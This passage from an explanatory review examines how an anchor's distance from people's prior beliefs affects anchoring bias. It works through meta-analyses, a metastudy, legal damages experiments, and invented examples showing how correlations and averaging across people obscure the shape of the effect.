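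The effects varied widely, and about 94 per cent of the variation reflects real differences between studies rather than chance. Schley and Weingarten found smaller effects, or none, when people merely came across the anchor, when it was random or referred to a different dimension, and when people had incentives or help in avoiding the bias. The effect also depended on whether the anchor gave information about direction. They do not list extremity as an influence. An earlier preprint, *50 Years of Anchoring*, mentions it only in the results of a new experiment that accompanied the meta-analysis.

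### A metastudy that varied extremity at random

That experiment, which had 1,968 participants, now has its own paper, *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*. A metastudy is a single large experiment in which researchers randomly vary many features of the design. Random assignment removes a problem with meta-analysis, which compares studies that used extreme anchors with studies that didn't, even though the two sets may also differ in their questions, participants and payments.

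In the preregistered metastudy, more extreme anchors produced larger effects. Cognitive load, which leaves people less attention for the judgement, also increased the effect. Debiasing and less informative (less diagnostic) anchors reduced it. Incentives, directional information, the precision of the anchor and a page break before the estimate made little or no difference. The effect was smaller among people who felt they knew more about the subject. In exploratory analyses, the anchor's diagnosticity and extremity appeared to matter most.

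The metastudy's results for incentives and directional information differ from those of the meta-analysis, where both seemed to matter. Studies that pay for accuracy may have other features that weaken anchoring, and so may studies with extreme anchors. The metastudy's result on extremity therefore deserves more weight than a comparison between studies.

That result's implications for the shape of the curve depend on how far the anchors were from people's beliefs, but the paper's abstract gives neither the anchors' values nor whether any was impossible. If the moderate anchors were one standard deviation from people's beliefs and the extreme ones three, a larger effect at three would fit any of the four possible shapes. If even the moderate anchors were outside most people's plausible range, a larger effect from the extreme ones would be evidence against a plateau.

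The researchers consider their results most consistent with insufficient adjustment and the noise account, and less consistent with selective accessibility and the persuasion account. The effect of cognitive load supports this reading better than the effect of extremity does. People with less attention to spare should stop adjusting sooner and make noisier judgements. They should also find it harder to search their memory for facts that fit the anchor, which would weaken anchoring under selective accessibility. But selective accessibility also predicts that effects grow with distance as long as people take the anchor seriously, so growth alone isn't evidence against it.

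The researchers' reading has two problems. Röseler and colleagues found that anchoring was no stronger under time pressure, which, like load, should cut adjustment short. The persuasion account can also explain some effect of load, because distracted people think of fewer objections.

### Studies that call their own anchors extreme

*The Anchoring Effect*, Townson's 2019 doctoral dissertation at Michigan State University, pooled 84 effects from 9,813 participants. The average correlation between anchor and estimate was 0.401. This is equivalent to a standardised difference of 0.88, which is close to Schley and Weingarten's average.

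Townson used each study's description of its anchors to classify it as extreme, if it explicitly mentioned using an implausible or extreme anchor, or plausible, if its anchors were realistic estimates. The average correlation was 0.420 for the 10 extreme effects and 0.473 for the 17 plausible ones. Townson writes in the abstract that extremity slightly weakened the effect, but the difference was not statistically significant. A rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.18 lower for extreme anchors to 0.07 higher.

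Even the direction of the difference between extreme and plausible anchors depends on one study. Marti and Wissler's experiment on damages supplied 500 of the 1,264 participants in the extreme category, and its correlation was only 0.31. Without it, the average for extreme anchors rises to about 0.50, above the average for plausible ones. Townson's correlation of 0.73 for the doctors who judged the chance of a pulmonary embolism looks too high, because Brewer and colleagues' own results imply about 0.5. Replacing 0.73 with 0.51 lowers the average for extreme anchors to 0.39 with Marti and Wissler's experiment and to 0.44 without it.

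The categories also measure distance poorly. They count the doctors' anchors of 1 and 90 per cent as extreme, although both are possible. Plous's nuclear war survey used almost the same anchors but appears in neither category. Townson also left out the best-known experiments with impossible anchors. Strack and Mussweiler's 1997 paper didn't qualify because each person saw several anchors. Townson excluded Mussweiler and Strack's 2001 paper, saying that its anchors differed in sign rather than size, which cannot be true of 214 and 271 years for Gandhi's age. The comparison therefore provides almost no evidence about impossible anchors.

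### Large demands in legal experiments

In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues (2021) predicted that medium anchors would have the largest effects. They pooled 93 effects from 29 studies of damages and prison terms, and analysed comparisons with an unanchored group separately from comparisons between two anchors. They converted the anchors into standard deviations within each type to put dollars and months on one scale. The table shows the average standardised effects (Cohen's d), with the number of effects in brackets.

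| Anchor value | Anchor against no anchor | High against low anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.43 (4) | 0.82 (5) |
| Medium | 0.59 (42) | 1.00 (25) |
| High | 0.19 (5) | 0.77 (7) |

Medium anchors had the largest effects in both designs, as predicted, but none of the differences between categories was statistically significant. The table shows very few effects in the outer categories, which is hard to explain. Bystranowski and colleagues say they drew the boundaries at the 25th and 75th percentiles, which should have put about a quarter of the effects in each outer category. Correcting for publication bias would lower the overall averages from 0.58 to 0.40 and from 0.91 to 0.62, and these reductions are about as large as most of the differences between categories.

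They also fitted a straight line to the effect sizes and found a slope close to zero. They take this as further support for a peak at moderate values, but the support is weak because effects that had levelled off would also produce a slope near zero.

Bystranowski and colleagues treated the absence of an anchor as an anchor of zero, so their study measured the anchor's size rather than its distance from belief. A demand for a million dollars would count as equally extreme for a sprained wrist and for paralysis, although jurors might expect to award almost nothing for the wrist and several million for the paralysis.

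Dividing the shift by the standard deviation creates a further problem for damages, because a few very large awards can increase the spread. Suppose jurors would award $100,000 on average without an anchor. A large demand raises the average to $200,000, with a standard deviation of $100,000, and an enormous one raises it to $300,000, with a standard deviation of $400,000. The shift doubles from $100,000 to $200,000, but the standardised effect halves from 1 to 0.5, so a smaller effect size for high anchors doesn't necessarily mean that a larger demand leads to a smaller award.

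### Nearly 89,000 individual estimates

*The Open Anchoring Quest Dataset* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2022) combines individual answers from 96 studies, each of which used at least two different anchors. Most meta-analyses use only each study's averages, which limits what they can show about how an anchor's effect changes with its distance from belief. The dataset has 88,914 estimates by 21,359 people on 412 questions. Each row contains one estimate, the anchor that preceded it, and details such as whether the anchor was explicitly random and whether the person answered a comparative question.

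The dataset was built mainly to find out whether some people are consistently more susceptible to anchors than others. The extremeness of anchors was considered as a possible influence on the reliability of individual scores, but the data paper reports no analysis of how distance changes the size of the anchoring effect.

The individual answers would allow such an analysis, especially where several studies asked the same question with different anchors. The main obstacle is measuring prior belief. The dataset gives the true answer for 355 of the questions, and where no true answer exists, it may use the average estimate of people who saw no anchor. But the truth can be a poor substitute for belief. One common question asks whether more or fewer than 100 babies are born each day in the United States. The true number is 10,267. Suppose someone would have guessed 1,000 without the anchor but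 answers 640 after seeing it. They have moved 40 per cent of the way from their belief to the anchor, but they seem to have moved 95 per cent of the way if the shift is measured from the truth.

Pooling can also discard information about the shape of the relationship between anchor and estimate. For studies whose anchors varied continuously, Röseler and colleagues calculated the correlation between anchor and estimate and converted it to Hedges' g. A study with 80 different anchors therefore contributes a single number, as does a study with two anchors.

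### One curve behind different summaries

The metastudy's larger effects, Townson's small difference and the weaker proportional pull in the lottery experiments could all come from one curve, in which an anchor's effect rises with distance and then levels off. If it levels off at three standard deviations from belief, an anchor at three has a larger effect than an anchor at one, but the same effect as an anchor at ten. Sampling error could make the anchor at ten look slightly weaker. The proportional pull falls by 70 per cent between three and ten because the same shift is divided by a larger distance.

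Correlations also hide the shape of the relationship, because they measure how well a straight line fits. Townson used correlations, as did Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020) in *Anchoring in Economics*, which pooled 53 studies of the prices at which people would buy or sell. When a study had more than two anchors, Townson checked for substantial departures from a straight line and recorded one linear effect if there were none.

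The next table uses an invented study to show how little a correlation can reveal. Equal numbers of people see an anchor one or three standard deviations above or below their belief, and estimates within each group have a standard deviation of 1.

| Curve | Shift at a distance of 1 | Shift at a distance of 3 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| Plateau | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
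| Rise, then fall | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.38 |

All three correlations are close to Townson's overall average of 0.401. Averaging thousands of such correlations would make the average more precise but would not show which curve produced it.

### How averaging people smooths the curve

A study that averages people with different plausible ranges can be misleading, even if it reports the shift at every distance. Suppose Carla, David and Elif all believe that a tower is 100 metres tall. Their estimates each shift by half a metre for every metre of anchor distance, up to a distance of 30 metres for Carla, 60 for David and 90 for Elif. Beyond that distance, a more distant anchor has no further effect.

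| Anchor (m) | Distance (m) | Carla's shift | David's shift | Elif's shift | Average shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | 30 | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 160 | 60 | 15 | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| 190 | 90 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 30 |
| 220 | 120 | 15 | 30 | 45 | 30 |

Each person's curve has a sharp corner, but the average rises by 15 metres, then 10, then 5, then not at all. A researcher who saw only the averages for the first three anchors would conclude that each person's estimate rises by less and less, although this is true of none of the three people. With hundreds of people and a wider variety of limits, the average would bend even more gradually. Averaging across questions also smooths the curve, because people are surer of some answers than of others.

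The average shift can also level off when no individual's shift does. Suppose that once the anchor is beyond Carla's, David's or Elif's limit, each further metre of distance reduces that person's shift by half a metre, until the anchor has no effect. At a distance of 60 metres, their shifts are 0, 30 and 30 metres. At 90 metres, they are 0, 15 and 45 metres. The average is 20 metres at both distances, which looks like a plateau, but David's shift has halved and Elif's has grown by half.
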